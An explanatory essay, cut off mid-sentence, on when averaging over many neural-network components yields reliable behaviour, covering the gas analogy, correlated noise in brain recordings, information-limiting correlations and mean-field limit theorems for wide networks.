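# Averaging over noisy components in neural networks: when it makes behavior reliable and when it fails

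## Why billions of unreliable parts might add up to a reliable whole

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on many numbers, called weights, that no programmer chose. Training starts from random values and gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs fit the training data. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Nobody knows what most of them contribute, and any one of them may be useless or slightly wrong, yet the network as a whole behaves fairly consistently. One possible reason is averaging. When a result is the sum of many small contributions, their errors fall in different directions and largely cancel. Physicists rely on this to predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. How far it applies to neural networks matters for AI safety because it affects whether people could trust such a system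 without understanding each weight.

### The gas analogy

People who doubt that neural networks can be trusted often call them "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a rectangular block of numbers). In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) explains where the phrase comes from. Developers create huge blocks of random numbers, with dimensions like 4096 by 512 by 1024, and training gradually adjusts the values. The resulting numbers are unintelligible in raw form, and many people conclude that developers should build AI from something else. 1a3orn is less sure, and the essay's subtitle suggests that such matrices are "(Maybe) the Best of All Possible Worlds".

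A sharper version of the complaint is that humans cannot secure matrices of 175 billion numbers. It seems to come from a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, notes that "secure" in the tweet meant secure against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

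The gas analogy disputes only the step from "there are too many numbers to inspect" to "nobody can predict what they do together". An engine can hold 10<sup>23</sup> gas molecules (about four litres of air), but that doesn't mean humans cannot secure it. Engineers can run engines because pressure, volume and temperature obey laws far simpler than a list of molecules. Someone can accept this argument and still think that aligning a superintelligent system is very hard, or impossible. The objects worth studying in a network are probably properties of very many weights together, just as pressure is a property of very many molecules.

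The most direct objection to the gas analogy is that a single weight, or a small fraction of the weights, can disproportionately affect a network's behavior, while no single molecule has much effect on a gas. Defenders of the analogy reply that training by small adjustments would hardly work if many weights were extremely sensitive, so networks must be fairly insensitive to small changes. That seems right, but training only requires this for most weights on most of the training data. A few weights could still have very large effects, and a small change could still make a large difference on unusual inputs.

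Another objection is that industrial chemists want the same substance every time and get it partly by holding the environment constant, whereas people want a language model to cope with many contexts and with aims that often compete. People also want to predict what the model will do over long stretches of work, when its earlier outputs come back to it as inputs, and such prediction may well get harder as models grow.

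Nor is bulk matter always so obliging. Chemists know of "disappearing polymorphs", crystal forms of a substance that they can make for years and then suddenly cannot, because a more stable form has turned up and its seeds convert every new batch. This happened in 1998 to the HIV drug ritonavir. Here one tiny crystal decides the fate of the whole batch, and no amount of averaging over the other molecules prevents it. (A defender can point out that the count is still not to blame. With more atoms the stable form would have appeared sooner, and nobody would have come to depend on the unstable one.)

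A subtler doubt concerns what kind of laws we can expect to find. Much of the mathematics of very large networks holds for almost any training data, even garbage. An engineer can use it to set the starting weights or the size of the adjustments, but it doesn't cover what a network learns only because its data are meaningful. Some theories do take the data into account, including "mean field" theories, which replace the many individual parts with their average effect. But even these tend to use only a coarse statistical description of the data, and they add no understanding of what the data mean. This objection doesn't refute the analogy with gases, but it does make the analogy less useful. Networks may have laws like the gas laws that are true and useful but can't be used to predict whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

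Some who share the original worry defend it on grounds that have little to do with size. Security engineers usually make complex systems safe by restricting how people build them. A programmer who writes software with proof in mind can often prove a good deal about it, but someone who tries to prove the same things about an unknown downloaded program may get nowhere, even if the program is short. For example, the Collatz problem asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. The rule is simple, yet for more than eighty years no one had proved the answer. On this view, which concedes the gas analogy's main point, the trouble with GPT-3's weights is where they came from, and a network with a thousand weights from the same source could be troublesome too.

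### Where a network adds things up

Averaging can only help where there is a sum, and each neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, computes one. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer consists of many neurons that all work on the same input, and the next layer works on their activations.

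Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input, computes something, and adds the result back in. Layers contain ordinary neurons and attention heads, and the attention heads carry information from one token to another. In GPT-3, the residual stream has 12,288 numbers per token and passes through 96 layers.

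A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. It usually corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and a later neuron can measure this with a weighted sum. "Component" here means any of these internal parts, from a weight to a whole layer, whose contribution is added to others.

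No sum in GPT-3 runs over all 175 billion weights. A neuron that takes the residual stream as input adds 12,288 products, and the final stream is the sum of a starting vector and the outputs of 96 layers. A calculation about averaging should use these numbers, which are far smaller than the 10<sup>23</sup> in the analogy.

### The law of large numbers and its conditions

Suppose that 10,000 components each estimate the same quantity. Their errors are independent, have a typical size of 1, and are as likely to be too high as too low. Because the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, their sum has a typical size of only 100, the square root of 10,000. Dividing by 10,000 to get the average leaves a typical error of 0.01, a hundredth of a single component's.

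The square root comes from the way random errors combine. Write σ for the typical size of one error (its standard deviation), so that its variance, the average of its square, is σ². For independent errors the variances add, which gives the sum of N of them a variance of Nσ² and a typical size of σ√N. The average is the sum divided by N:

typical error of the average = σ√N / N = σ/√N

According to the law of large numbers, the average of many weakly dependent contributions, none of them dominant, approaches its expected value. The central limit theorem describes the remaining error, which for independent contributions with finite variance roughly follows a bell-shaped Gaussian curve and shrinks as 1/√N. In the example, the average misses by more than 0.03 only about three times in a thousand.

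In practice this takes many parts, and the returns diminish. A hundred parts reduce the error to 0.1 and a million reduce it to 0.001, so each further tenfold reduction requires a hundred times as many parts.

The parts also need comparable weights in the average. If one component has half the total weight and the other 9,999 share the rest equally, the typical error is 0.5σ, instead of the 0.01σ that equal weights would give. When the weights add up to 1, the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of their squares. Here that sum is almost exactly one quarter, nearly all of it from the one large component. Four equally weighted components would give about the same error, so the effective number of parts is about four.

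Finally, the errors have to be at most weakly dependent. If every component shares an error of 0.1, for example because they all learned from the same mistaken data, the average includes that error whether there are ten components or ten billion. This condition is the easiest to overlook because a network can have many equal components and still violate it.

### Schrödinger's rule, and the gene that breaks it

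The physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained the same arithmetic in *What Is Life?* (1944). Physical laws about bulk matter are statistical, he explained, and have a relative error of about 1/√n, where n is the number of molecules that take part. If a volume of gas ought to contain 100 molecules, a count will typically be off by about 10, or 10 percent. If it ought to contain a million, the count will typically be off by about 1,000, or a tenth of a percent. For 10<sup>23</sup> molecules, the error is about three parts in a trillion.

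For a sum of 12,288 terms in GPT-3, the rule gives just under 1 percent if all the conditions hold. This is good enough for many purposes, but far less certain than the gas laws.

Schrödinger introduced the √n rule to show that genes are an exception to it. He estimated that a gene contains at most a few million atoms, and perhaps only about a thousand. By the √n rule, a gene that small would be far too erratic to pass on anything. Yet genes pass almost unchanged from one generation to the next. His example was the protruding lower lip of the Habsburgs, which portraits record over several centuries. He concluded that a gene must get its reliability some other way, and proposed that it is a molecule whose chemical bonds hold the atoms in one arrangement. The atoms need a jolt above a certain energy to reach a different arrangement, and body heat rarely supplies one. Smaller jolts leave the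 arrangement unchanged, so their effects cannot accumulate.

A few parts can be extremely reliable without averaging if something blocks small disturbances. A neuron that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative does this crudely.

### Parts in parallel and parts in series

The parts discussed so far work in parallel, each contributing to one total, and adding more of them can make that total more reliable. Adding parts in series, where each depends on the one before, makes the whole less reliable. *The reliability problem in a nutshell*, a short note on an argument by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, states that if each of N components in a large program is right with probability p, the whole program is right with probability at most p<sup>N</sup>. With 100 components that are each right 99 percent of the time, that limit is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. For 10,000 components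 to work together nine times out of ten, each could fail only about once in 95,000 tries.

Shared failures make a chain more reliable, although they make an average less so. The figure of 0.37 is for independent failures. If the 100 components tended to fail on the same occasions, the chain would succeed more often, and if they only ever failed all together, it would succeed 99 percent of the time.

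In a neural network, the neurons within a layer work in parallel, while the layers form a chain. The chain isn't strict, because each layer only adds to what is already in the residual stream. A language model that writes out a long solution adds another chain, because each new token depends on the ones before it and one mistake can make the rest wrong.

The reliability of a chain depends on whether each step enlarges or shrinks the errors it receives. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this point about human brains. If chaos amplified the random jostling of atoms at every scale, atomic accidents would affect what people do. But if there is no chaos at some intermediate scale, such as the firing of neurons, averaging over atoms and proteins makes that scale predictable, and the randomness beneath it doesn't affect behavior. The same applies to the layers of a network. If each of 96 layers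 enlarged an incoming error by a tenth, the error would grow about 9,400-fold, far more than the hundredfold reduction that averaging over 10,000 components can provide. If each layer of a network of the same width instead shrank the error by a tenth, almost none of it would remain.

### What counts as noise in a deterministic program

Noise may seem an odd word to use about a trained network, because its weights are fixed and the same input leads through the same arithmetic to the same output. There are small exceptions. Computers round their numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits, and many chips do not keep to a fixed order. Most chatbots also pick each token partly at random, by design. But people who call a network's components noisy usually mean neither of these.

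Noise here means the part of a component's contribution that does not serve the output. It often varies with the input. For example, a neuron that helps to detect French might also respond to chemical formulas, so on a page of chemistry it adds a little false evidence of French. The input determines this error, but it looks random to anyone who does not know which page is coming, and the false evidence from thousands of such neurons may cancel as random errors would.

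Noise can also vary between training runs. Two runs that start from different random weights, or process the data in a different order, produce different networks. In work listed by the Montreal AI institute Mila, Gul Sena Altintas and co-authors showed that extremely small disturbances during an early "chaotic" phase of training reliably cause otherwise identical runs to diverge. They note that it is less clear how much the finished networks differ in ways that matter. Researchers also sometimes add noise deliberately, by switching off neurons at random during training or by adding random numbers to the activations to see how much the output can tolerate.

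An average only protects against the kind of variation it averages over, so it matters which kind an argument is about. If someone proves that very large networks come out nearly the same whatever their starting weights, a developer who repeats a training run can expect much the same model again. That is useful, but it doesn't help with a strange input on which all of those models fail in the same way.

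Reliable here means predictable, and a predictable system can still be a bad one. If ten thousand thermometers all read two degrees too high, and each also has its own random error of one degree, their average will be within about 0.01 degrees of the wrong temperature. Adding more thermometers shrinks the random error but leaves the two-degree error in place. Similarly, the gas laws that make the engine in the analogy predictable also hold in a boiler that is about to burst, and they are useful because an engineer can work out the pressure beforehand and fit a valve. A model that a certain jailbreak works on every time is reliable in this sense, but it is not secure in Yudkowsky's sense.

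## How correlation limits what averaging can remove

The 1/√N rule assumes independent errors, which a trained network is unlikely to have. Its components learned from the same data and respond to the same input, so many of their errors probably occur together. Correlation measures how strongly two errors go together. It is 1 if they always rise and fall together, 0 if they show no such tendency, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Even a small correlation can greatly limit how much error averaging removes. If every pair among 10,000 components has a correlation of 0.01, averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging 99 independent components.

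### The floor under an average

Take N components whose errors each have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of the N individual variances plus a term ρσ² for each of the N(N−1) ways to pick one component and then another. Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/N

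The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't depend on N. When ρ is positive, we can treat each error as the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ², identical in every component, and an individual part with variance (1−ρ)σ², uncorrelated across components. Averaging reduces the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

The effective number is how many independent components would give the same variance. Setting σ² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

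effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

With N = 10,000, ρ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the effective number is 10,000/100.99, or about 99. The typical error of the average is 0.10, compared with 0.01 if the errors were independent. Adding more components would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ = 100 and the error can't fall below σ√ρ = 0.10. The table gives the effective number for other cases.

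| Correlation of each pair | 100 components | 10,000 components | 1,000,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 5,000 | 9,901 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Such small correlations matter because there are so many pairs. Ten thousand components form about 50 million pairs, so a correlation of 0.0001 between components is enough to double the total variance. For a neuron in GPT-3 that adds 12,288 products, Schrödinger's rule gives an error of just under 1 percent, but a correlation of 0.01 between the products would raise it to about 10 percent.

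Neuroscientists encountered this limit early. A neuron in the brain responds somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same thing, and they call this variation noise. Yet some single neurons in a monkey's visual cortex distinguish directions of motion about as well as the monkey does. This is puzzling if the brain averages over many such neurons, because averaging out independent noise should make the monkey far better than any one of them. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously and found that the correlation between their noise averaged 0.12. They called this relatively weak, but their analysis showed that it could severely limit what a pool of neurons can signal. By the formula above, a plain average over any number of such neurons reduces noise no more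 than an average over about eight independent ones.

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, analyze a similar case, with identical neurons that are each either active or silent. They measure how well the neurons distinguish two stimuli by squaring the difference between the average number of active neurons for each stimulus and dividing by the variance of that number. At a correlation of 0.1, which they consider typical of the cortex and the retina, 100 neurons reach a value of 9 and 1,000 neurons reach only 10. Independent neurons would reach 100 and 1,000. Results like these made correlated noise look like a defect of the brain, but these results assume that all neurons respond alike and that the brain only adds up their activity.

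### Which noise the readout picks up

A neuron, whether in a brain or in a computer, doesn't usually take a plain average, because its weights differ and some are negative. Call the list of its weights w, the readout. To work out the noise in the result, one also needs the covariance matrix Σ, a table with a row and a column for every component. The entry in row i and column j is the correlation of errors i and j multiplied by their typical sizes. The noise variance of the readout is then wᵀΣw, which means: multiply each entry by the weights of its row and its column, and add up the results. If all errors have variance σ² and all pairs have correlation ρ, this becomes

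wᵀΣw = (1−ρ)σ² × (sum of the squared weights) + ρσ² × (sum of the weights)²

A plain average, where each of the N weights is 1/N, gives the earlier formula. The first term grows if a few weights are much larger than the rest. The second term contains the shared noise and vanishes if the weights add up to zero.

Strong positive correlation between errors helps when one reading is subtracted from another. Suppose someone measures how much warmer it is indoors than outdoors by subtracting one thermometer's reading from another's. If both read two degrees too high, the difference is still right. If their errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a variance of 2σ²(1−0.9), or 0.2σ², a tenth of what two independent thermometers would give.

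Subtraction only works if it leaves the signal in place. The difference between two thermometers in the same room is very precise, but it doesn't reveal the room's temperature. Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding*, showed the same thing using 30 neurons from the auditory midbrain of guinea pigs, which had been recorded one at a time, and correlations they added artificially. When they filled a simulated population with copies of a single neuron, even a low correlation capped the accuracy of the best linear readout. In populations built from all 30, most neurons fired more as the sounds at the two ears became more alike, but by different amounts, and four fired less. A linear readout could use these differences, and its accuracy grew in proportion to the number of neurons. This was a favorable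 case, because the added noise pushed all the neurons in roughly the same direction, which makes it the easiest kind to subtract.

Negative correlation helps a readout that adds. Two errors with a correlation of −0.9 nearly cancel, and by the formula for the effective number their average is as good as one over 20 independent components. A large group can't have anything like −0.9 between every pair, since three errors can't all be opposite to one another. The lowest correlation that all pairs among N components can have is −1/(N−1), or about −0.0001 for 10,000 components. But even −0.00009 would raise the effective number from 10,000 to about 100,000. (The same sum of variances and covariances applies to the layers of a transformer, where a later layer could offset the errors of an earlier one.)

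The average correlation can therefore be a poor guide to how much noise averaging removes. Suppose half of 10,000 components rise with the quantity of interest and half fall, so the readout adds the first half and subtracts the second. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the shared noise cancels. If instead the correlation is 0.01 within each half and −0.01 between the halves, the average over all pairs is almost exactly zero, but the shared noise has the same pattern as the readout and the error is back at 0.10.

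### Noise that imitates the signal

Moreno-Bote and colleagues generalized this harmful pattern in *Information-limiting correlations* (2014). The neurons represent a quantity s, such as the tilt of a line, and f(s) is the list of their average responses to it. The derivative f′ lists how quickly each average response changes with s. Noise along f′ alters all the responses exactly as a small change in s would, so no readout can tell the two apart. The correlations this noise produces are called differential correlations.

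The covariance matrix is then Σ₀ + εf′f′ᵀ, where Σ₀ describes all the other noise and ε is the variance of the false changes in s. Consider any linear readout whose output rises by one when s rises by one, so that wᵀf′ = 1. Its noise variance is

wᵀΣw = wᵀΣ₀w + ε(wᵀf′)² = wᵀΣ₀w + ε

Every properly calibrated readout picks up the same extra ε, whatever its weights. Information, in the sense that matters here (linear Fisher information), is one divided by the smallest variance that a calibrated linear readout can have. If it would be I₀ without the differential correlations, the smallest variance with them is 1/I₀ + ε, and so

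I = 1 / (1/I₀ + ε) = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

Even if I₀ grows without limit as neurons join the population, I stays below 1/ε. With 10,000 neurons that would each contribute an information of 1 to I₀, and ε = 0.01, the variance is 0.0101 and the error is 0.10. The error is the same as in the first example, but here no choice of weights can subtract the shared noise.

Noise of this kind may come from shared input. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population, so they inherit its noise along with its signal. Adding more cortical neurons can't remove noise that was already in the input. Later layers of an artificial network have a similar problem. If an early layer represents a Portuguese sentence as Spanish, thousands of later neurons may receive the same error.

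*Information-limiting correlations* also points out that removing correlations in general need not increase information, and that differential correlations are probably very small and masked by harmless ones. In the example, they amount to 0.01 for each pair, while an estimate of one pair's correlation from 300 repetitions is typically off by about 0.06, so nobody could find them by looking at pairs one at a time.

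### Looking for a ceiling in the mouse visual cortex

A ceiling on information should still be visible as the number of neurons grows. Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, built a microscope that can follow 1,000 to 2,000 neurons at once and used it on the primary visual cortex of five mice. The mice watched moving stripes tilted 30 degrees to one side or the other, with 217 to 332 usable trials for each tilt. The noise correlation between pairs of neurons averaged 0.06. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which preserves each neuron's responses but destroys the correlations. Information grew in proportion to the number of neurons in the shuffled data, but levelled off above roughly 1,000 neurons in the real data.

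With a uniform correlation of 0.06, a plain average would be worth at most 17 independent neurons. The curve that Rumyantsev and colleagues fitted to their data, which has the same form as the formula for I, implies a ceiling of about 400 to 750 independent neurons. The ceilings differ because of the direction of the noise. The largest pattern of shared noise was about ten times as large as any other, but it barely affected accuracy because it lay nearly at right angles to the difference between the responses to the two tilts. The third-largest pattern, which was much smaller, pointed mainly along that difference and limited accuracy. A readout that ignored the correlations did nearly as well as the best linear one, as one would expect when the limiting noise resembles the signal.

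The ceiling may also limit what the animal can perceive. Five more mice saw stripes tilted by only 6 degrees, and from their neural activity the researchers calculated that the smallest tilts a mouse should be able to distinguish are ±2.4 degrees. Behavioral tests of mouse vision suggest ±2.3 degrees, though the researchers think the close agreement is probably luck.

In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) extrapolated from recordings of fewer neurons, 273 to 386 at a time in 16 sessions with four mice. If each neuron adds the same amount to I₀, a plot of 1/I against 1/N should be a straight line, and its height where 1/N reaches zero is ε. The plots were almost perfectly straight, and ε was above zero. Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, out of hundreds of thousands in that part of the brain,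 would carry 95 percent of the available information. Information approaches its ceiling slowly as neurons are added, so this estimate conflicts less with a plateau near 1,000 neurons than it seems to. The fit by Rumyantsev and colleagues would put the 95 percent mark at roughly 8,000 to 14,000 neurons.

More recently, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) disputed that there is a ceiling on information. In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, they reanalyzed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice that were shown stripes tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. They separated the noise into uncorrelated patterns and measured how much of the signal lay along each. Larger patterns of noise contained more of the signal, in proportion to their variance raised to a power γ. A ceiling requires γ to exceed a critical value. In the mouse they describe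 in most detail, γ was 1.415 and the critical value was 1.859. The measured γ was below the critical value in all five mice, even after they corrected for the limited number of trials. Some of the shared noise pointed along the signal, but enough of the signal lay along smaller patterns of noise for information to keep growing with the number of neurons.

In that mouse, though, information grows slowly, roughly as N<sup>0.52</sup>, so the typical error shrinks as about 1/N<sup>0.26</sup>. Reducing the error tenfold would take about 7,400 times as many neurons, compared with 100 times if the noise were independent.

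Moosavi and colleagues also criticize the earlier evidence, arguing that a curve with a ceiling can fit the data very well even if the information has no ceiling, because nobody knows ε in advance and I₀ could grow in many different ways. Rumyantsev and colleagues had reduced the activity to five dimensions before measuring information. When Moosavi and colleagues applied that method to simulated neurons whose information has no ceiling, the measured information still reached one.

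Moosavi and colleagues also corrected the theory. *Information-limiting correlations* had claimed that only differential correlations can limit information, but its proof covered only particular covariance matrices. They proved the claim for larger and larger samples from one fixed population, where information keeps rising toward a limit. If the population itself grows, for example because new neurons are born, information can approach a limit without any differential correlations. In artificial networks, measuring more and more neurons of one trained network means sampling from a fixed population, but a wider network trained from scratch is a new population, so the theorem doesn't cover the step from one network to the other.

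Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, found a small amount of such limiting noise in the same recordings, which implies a ceiling, but a high one. They divided the neurons into two halves, estimated the tilt from each half, and calculated the covariance of the two errors. Noise private to each half tends to cancel out of the covariance, leaving only the noise that shifts both estimates together. In simulations, making all neurons more or less active together correlated the neurons but left the two errors largely uncorrelated, as it should. The shared noise had a typical size of 0.26 degrees for the mice that saw tilts between 43 and 47 degrees, and 0.82 degrees in another set of recordings with tilts from the whole circle.

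The journal eLife, which published this work, assessed the evidence for the method's robustness as incomplete. The estimate of 0.26 degrees was also still falling slightly as Le and Wei included more than 5,000 neurons, as expected if information grew slowly without a ceiling, so it remains open whether there is a strict limit. Even without one, adding neurons would reduce the error far more slowly than 1/√N, so size alone would still be a poor way to get reliability.

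### When correlated noise helps

Neighboring neurons in the retina often respond to similar things and share a lot of noise. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, argue that this combination can help the neurons convey information about the stimulus. Positive correlation adds noise to the sum of two neurons' responses and removes noise from their difference. When the correlation is weak, the pair loses more information from the sum than it gains from the difference. When the correlation is strong enough, the difference becomes so precise that the pair conveys more about the stimulus than two independent neurons with the same individual noise would, unless the stimulus makes both neurons' responses rise and fall exactly together. In recordings from a rat's retina, correlated noise mostly reduced the information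 about a flickering checkerboard but increased the information about moving disks.

For whole images, Mahuas and colleagues found that correlated noise blurs broad features and sharpens fine details. This is a net benefit if the broad features were already clear, but it still makes a readout that uses the sum less accurate. Whether the noise is harmful therefore depends on what the next stage must compute.

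In most recordings, shared noise does more harm than good. Panzeri, Janotte and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* and found that neurons with similar responses usually have positively correlated noise, a combination that limits information. Helpful correlations are relatively rare. Panzeri and colleagues also concluded that variety among neurons weakens the limit, because the noise is then less likely to have the same pattern as the signal.

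### What to measure in an artificial network

To apply the formula to an artificial network, a researcher first chooses a sum and its readout, such as one neuron and its incoming weights. The researcher then collects inputs that share the property of interest but otherwise differ, because the noise here is the variation over inputs. If the neuron detects French, the inputs could be several thousand French passages on different subjects. Each component contributes its activation times its weight, and its noise on a passage is that contribution minus its average contribution over all the passages.

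The researcher can then compare the variance of the total with the sum of the variances of the individual contributions. If the variance of the total is 100 times that sum, averaging 10,000 equal components reduces noise only as much as averaging 100 independent ones. This comparison doesn't require estimates of the 75 million pairwise correlations among 12,288 components. It is also far easier in a network than in a brain, because researchers can record every activation, know the readout exactly, and run as many inputs as they like. They could test whether some other readout could avoid the shared noise by using Le and Wei's method of training separate decoders on two halves of the neurons and measuring how far their errors agree.

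Variances and covariances can't reveal an error that is the same on every passage, like the thermometers' two degrees. To find such an error, the researcher has to check the average output against the right answers. Components that err almost independently on newspaper French may also err together on a medieval poem, so the researcher has to measure the effective number on the kinds of input for which the network needs to be reliable.

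## What is proved about averaging over many neurons

Before training, a network's weights are independent because a random number generator produced them. Training might destroy this independence, since all the neurons adjust to the same data. But for some simple networks, mathematicians have proved that enough independence remains for the law of large numbers to apply. As such a network gets wider, training runs that start from different random weights produce increasingly similar outputs. The noise in these theorems varies between training runs, not between inputs.

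### A network that is literally an average

Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study a network with one layer of N neurons, whose output is the average of the neurons' contributions. If θ<sub>i</sub> stands for all the weights of neuron i, and σ(x, θ<sub>i</sub>) for what that neuron contributes on input x, then

output(x) = [σ(x, θ<sub>1</sub>) + σ(x, θ<sub>2</sub>) + … + σ(x, θ<sub>N</sub>)] / N

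At each training step the network receives one example, an input x with its correct answer y, and the weights of every neuron change by

change in θ<sub>i</sub> = (α/N) × [y − output(x)] × (gradient of σ(x, θ<sub>i</sub>))

Here α sets the speed of training, the term in square brackets is the network's error on the example, and the gradient points in the direction in which the neuron's contribution rises fastest. The theorem also allows a little random noise in each step. Because each step is of order 1/N, a neuron needs about N steps to change noticeably, so one unit of training time in the theory is N steps.

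The other neurons affect this change only through the network's output, which is an average. At the start the weights are independent random draws, so for large N the average is almost the same whichever weights are drawn. Each neuron therefore responds to an almost predictable error, and its change depends on its own weights and the data but hardly at all on any other particular neuron. The neurons stay almost independent after the step, so the next average is almost predictable too, and so on. Mathematicians call this "propagation of chaos", where chaos means independence. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, called the mean-field limit, the proportion of neurons with any given weights follows an equation with no randomness.

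The training examples are a source of shared noise, because an unusual example pushes all the neurons at once. Averaging over neurons can't remove this noise, but it still shrinks as the network gets wider. By time t the network has been trained on about Nt examples, each of which gave a random push of order 1/N. The sum of these pushes has a typical size of √(Nt)/N, or √t/√N. In this theory, part of a wider network's reliability therefore comes from averaging over more data.

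For large N the trained network is close to

output(x) ≈ limit(x) + Z(x)/√N

where Z(x) is a Gaussian random quantity with mean zero. Earlier theorems had already established fluctuations of this size. Descours and colleagues derived a formula for the variance of Z at each input, which adds up the effects of the random initial weights and the random examples. In principle someone could use it to work out how much a prediction would vary between runs without training many networks. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, extended the result to quantities that are not plain averages, such as the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). A smooth function of a nearly constant quantity is itself nearly constant, so these fluctuations also shrink as 1/√N.

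### What the proof needs

The initial weights must be independent draws from one distribution with a limited range. The function σ must be smooth and bounded, which prevents any single neuron from dominating the output when combined with the division by N. Each training example must be a fresh, independent draw, but real training data contain many near-duplicates.

Adding neurons doesn't make an average more reliable if the new neurons make the same errors as the existing ones. Suppose we copy every neuron in a network of 5,000. For every input, the average over the 10,000 neurons equals the average over the original 5,000. The copies stay identical during training because they have the same gradients, unless the training procedure adds separate noise to each neuron. The two errors in each pair have a correlation of 1, so the effective number of neurons is still 5,000.

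The theorem also assumes a fixed training time as N grows. In the usual proofs, a small gap between the real network and its limit can grow by a constant factor per unit of time. If the factor is e, about 2.7, then each extra unit of time requires e², or about 7.4, times as many neurons for the same guarantee. Earlier guarantees with a reasonable number of neurons held only up to a time of about log d, where d is the input dimension. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) gives conditions under which the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of d and of the training time. Under those conditions, the guarantee can cover the whole of training.

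### How scaling decides whether neurons learn

Theorists also study networks in which the sum over neurons is divided by √N instead of N. This choice determines whether an infinitely wide network learns features.

At the start the contributions have random signs, so N of them add up to about √N, and dividing by √N gives an output of order 1. Training then shifts all the neurons in directions that reduce the error, so their shifts add up instead of cancelling. If each contribution shifts by only 1/√N, the sum shifts by N × 1/√N = √N and the output by 1, which is enough to fit the data. Each neuron therefore has to change less as the network gets wider. In the limit of infinite width, the neurons keep their random initial features and only the way they are combined changes, which is called "lazy" training. If the sum is divided by N instead, a shift of δ in every contribution changes the output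 by δ. The neurons must then change by a fixed amount however many there are, so they learn features even in the limit.

Dividing a sum over N neurons by √N, rather than by N, leaves the output random even at infinite width. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) trained sets of 150 such networks, with 30 neurons in each hidden layer, on handwritten digits, small photographs and simulated readings from a particle detector. As they increased the amount of training data, the average loss and its spread between networks fell in proportion, so the relative spread levelled off. The value it reached was of the same order of magnitude as the one they calculated for infinite width.

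In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) removed this leftover randomness by subtracting each lazy network's initial output. In 500 networks of 100 neurons, the remaining variance closely matched a theory in which it shrinks as 1/N. They also trained two-layer networks in the feature-learning scaling on a single example. Squared deviations from the infinite-width limit again fell as 1/N, and predictions on a new input varied less among networks with stronger feature learning.

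A single training example is an easy case. In a simplified model with P unrelated examples and a network of width N, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance of the training error grows as P/N, and that their approximation breaks down once P is comparable to N. Real examples have a lot in common, so the ratio for a language model isn't just its number of training tokens divided by its width. But whether a network counts as wide still depends on the difficulty of its task.

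### Does the theory depend on the data?

The convergence theorem requires independent examples whose answers are not too extreme. Random answers meet this requirement, so the theorem holds just as well for meaningless data.

The complaint is more serious for lazy networks. Their predictions depend on a kernel, a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. One common kernel multiplies each neuron's activation on the first input by its activation on the second and averages the products over the layer. In the lazy limit, the random starting weights determine the kernel, and training doesn't alter it. The kernel would therefore assign two photographs the same similarity whether the task was to sort them by animal or by background.

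Feature-learning limits do depend on the task. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derived kernels that adapt to the training data, including the labels. The resulting predictions agreed well with those of a real network of 5,000 neurons trained on 300 photographs from two classes, provided that training also pulled the weights toward zero. On standard tests, the adaptive kernels achieved a lower loss than the lazy ones.

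This answers only half of the objection. The theorem establishes that wide networks behave alike, but their shared behavior depends on the data, and predicting it requires solving the mean-field equation for the actual data. Even in a one-dimensional example, Descours and colleagues didn't solve the equation directly, but approximated the limit by training a very wide network. The equivalent for a language model would be to train it and observe its behavior.

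### Deep networks and real tasks

Current models have many layers. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a limit theorem for networks that have a residual stream, as transformers do. If the stream has D numbers, and there are L layers with M neurons each, then the trained network differs from its limit by at most a constant times

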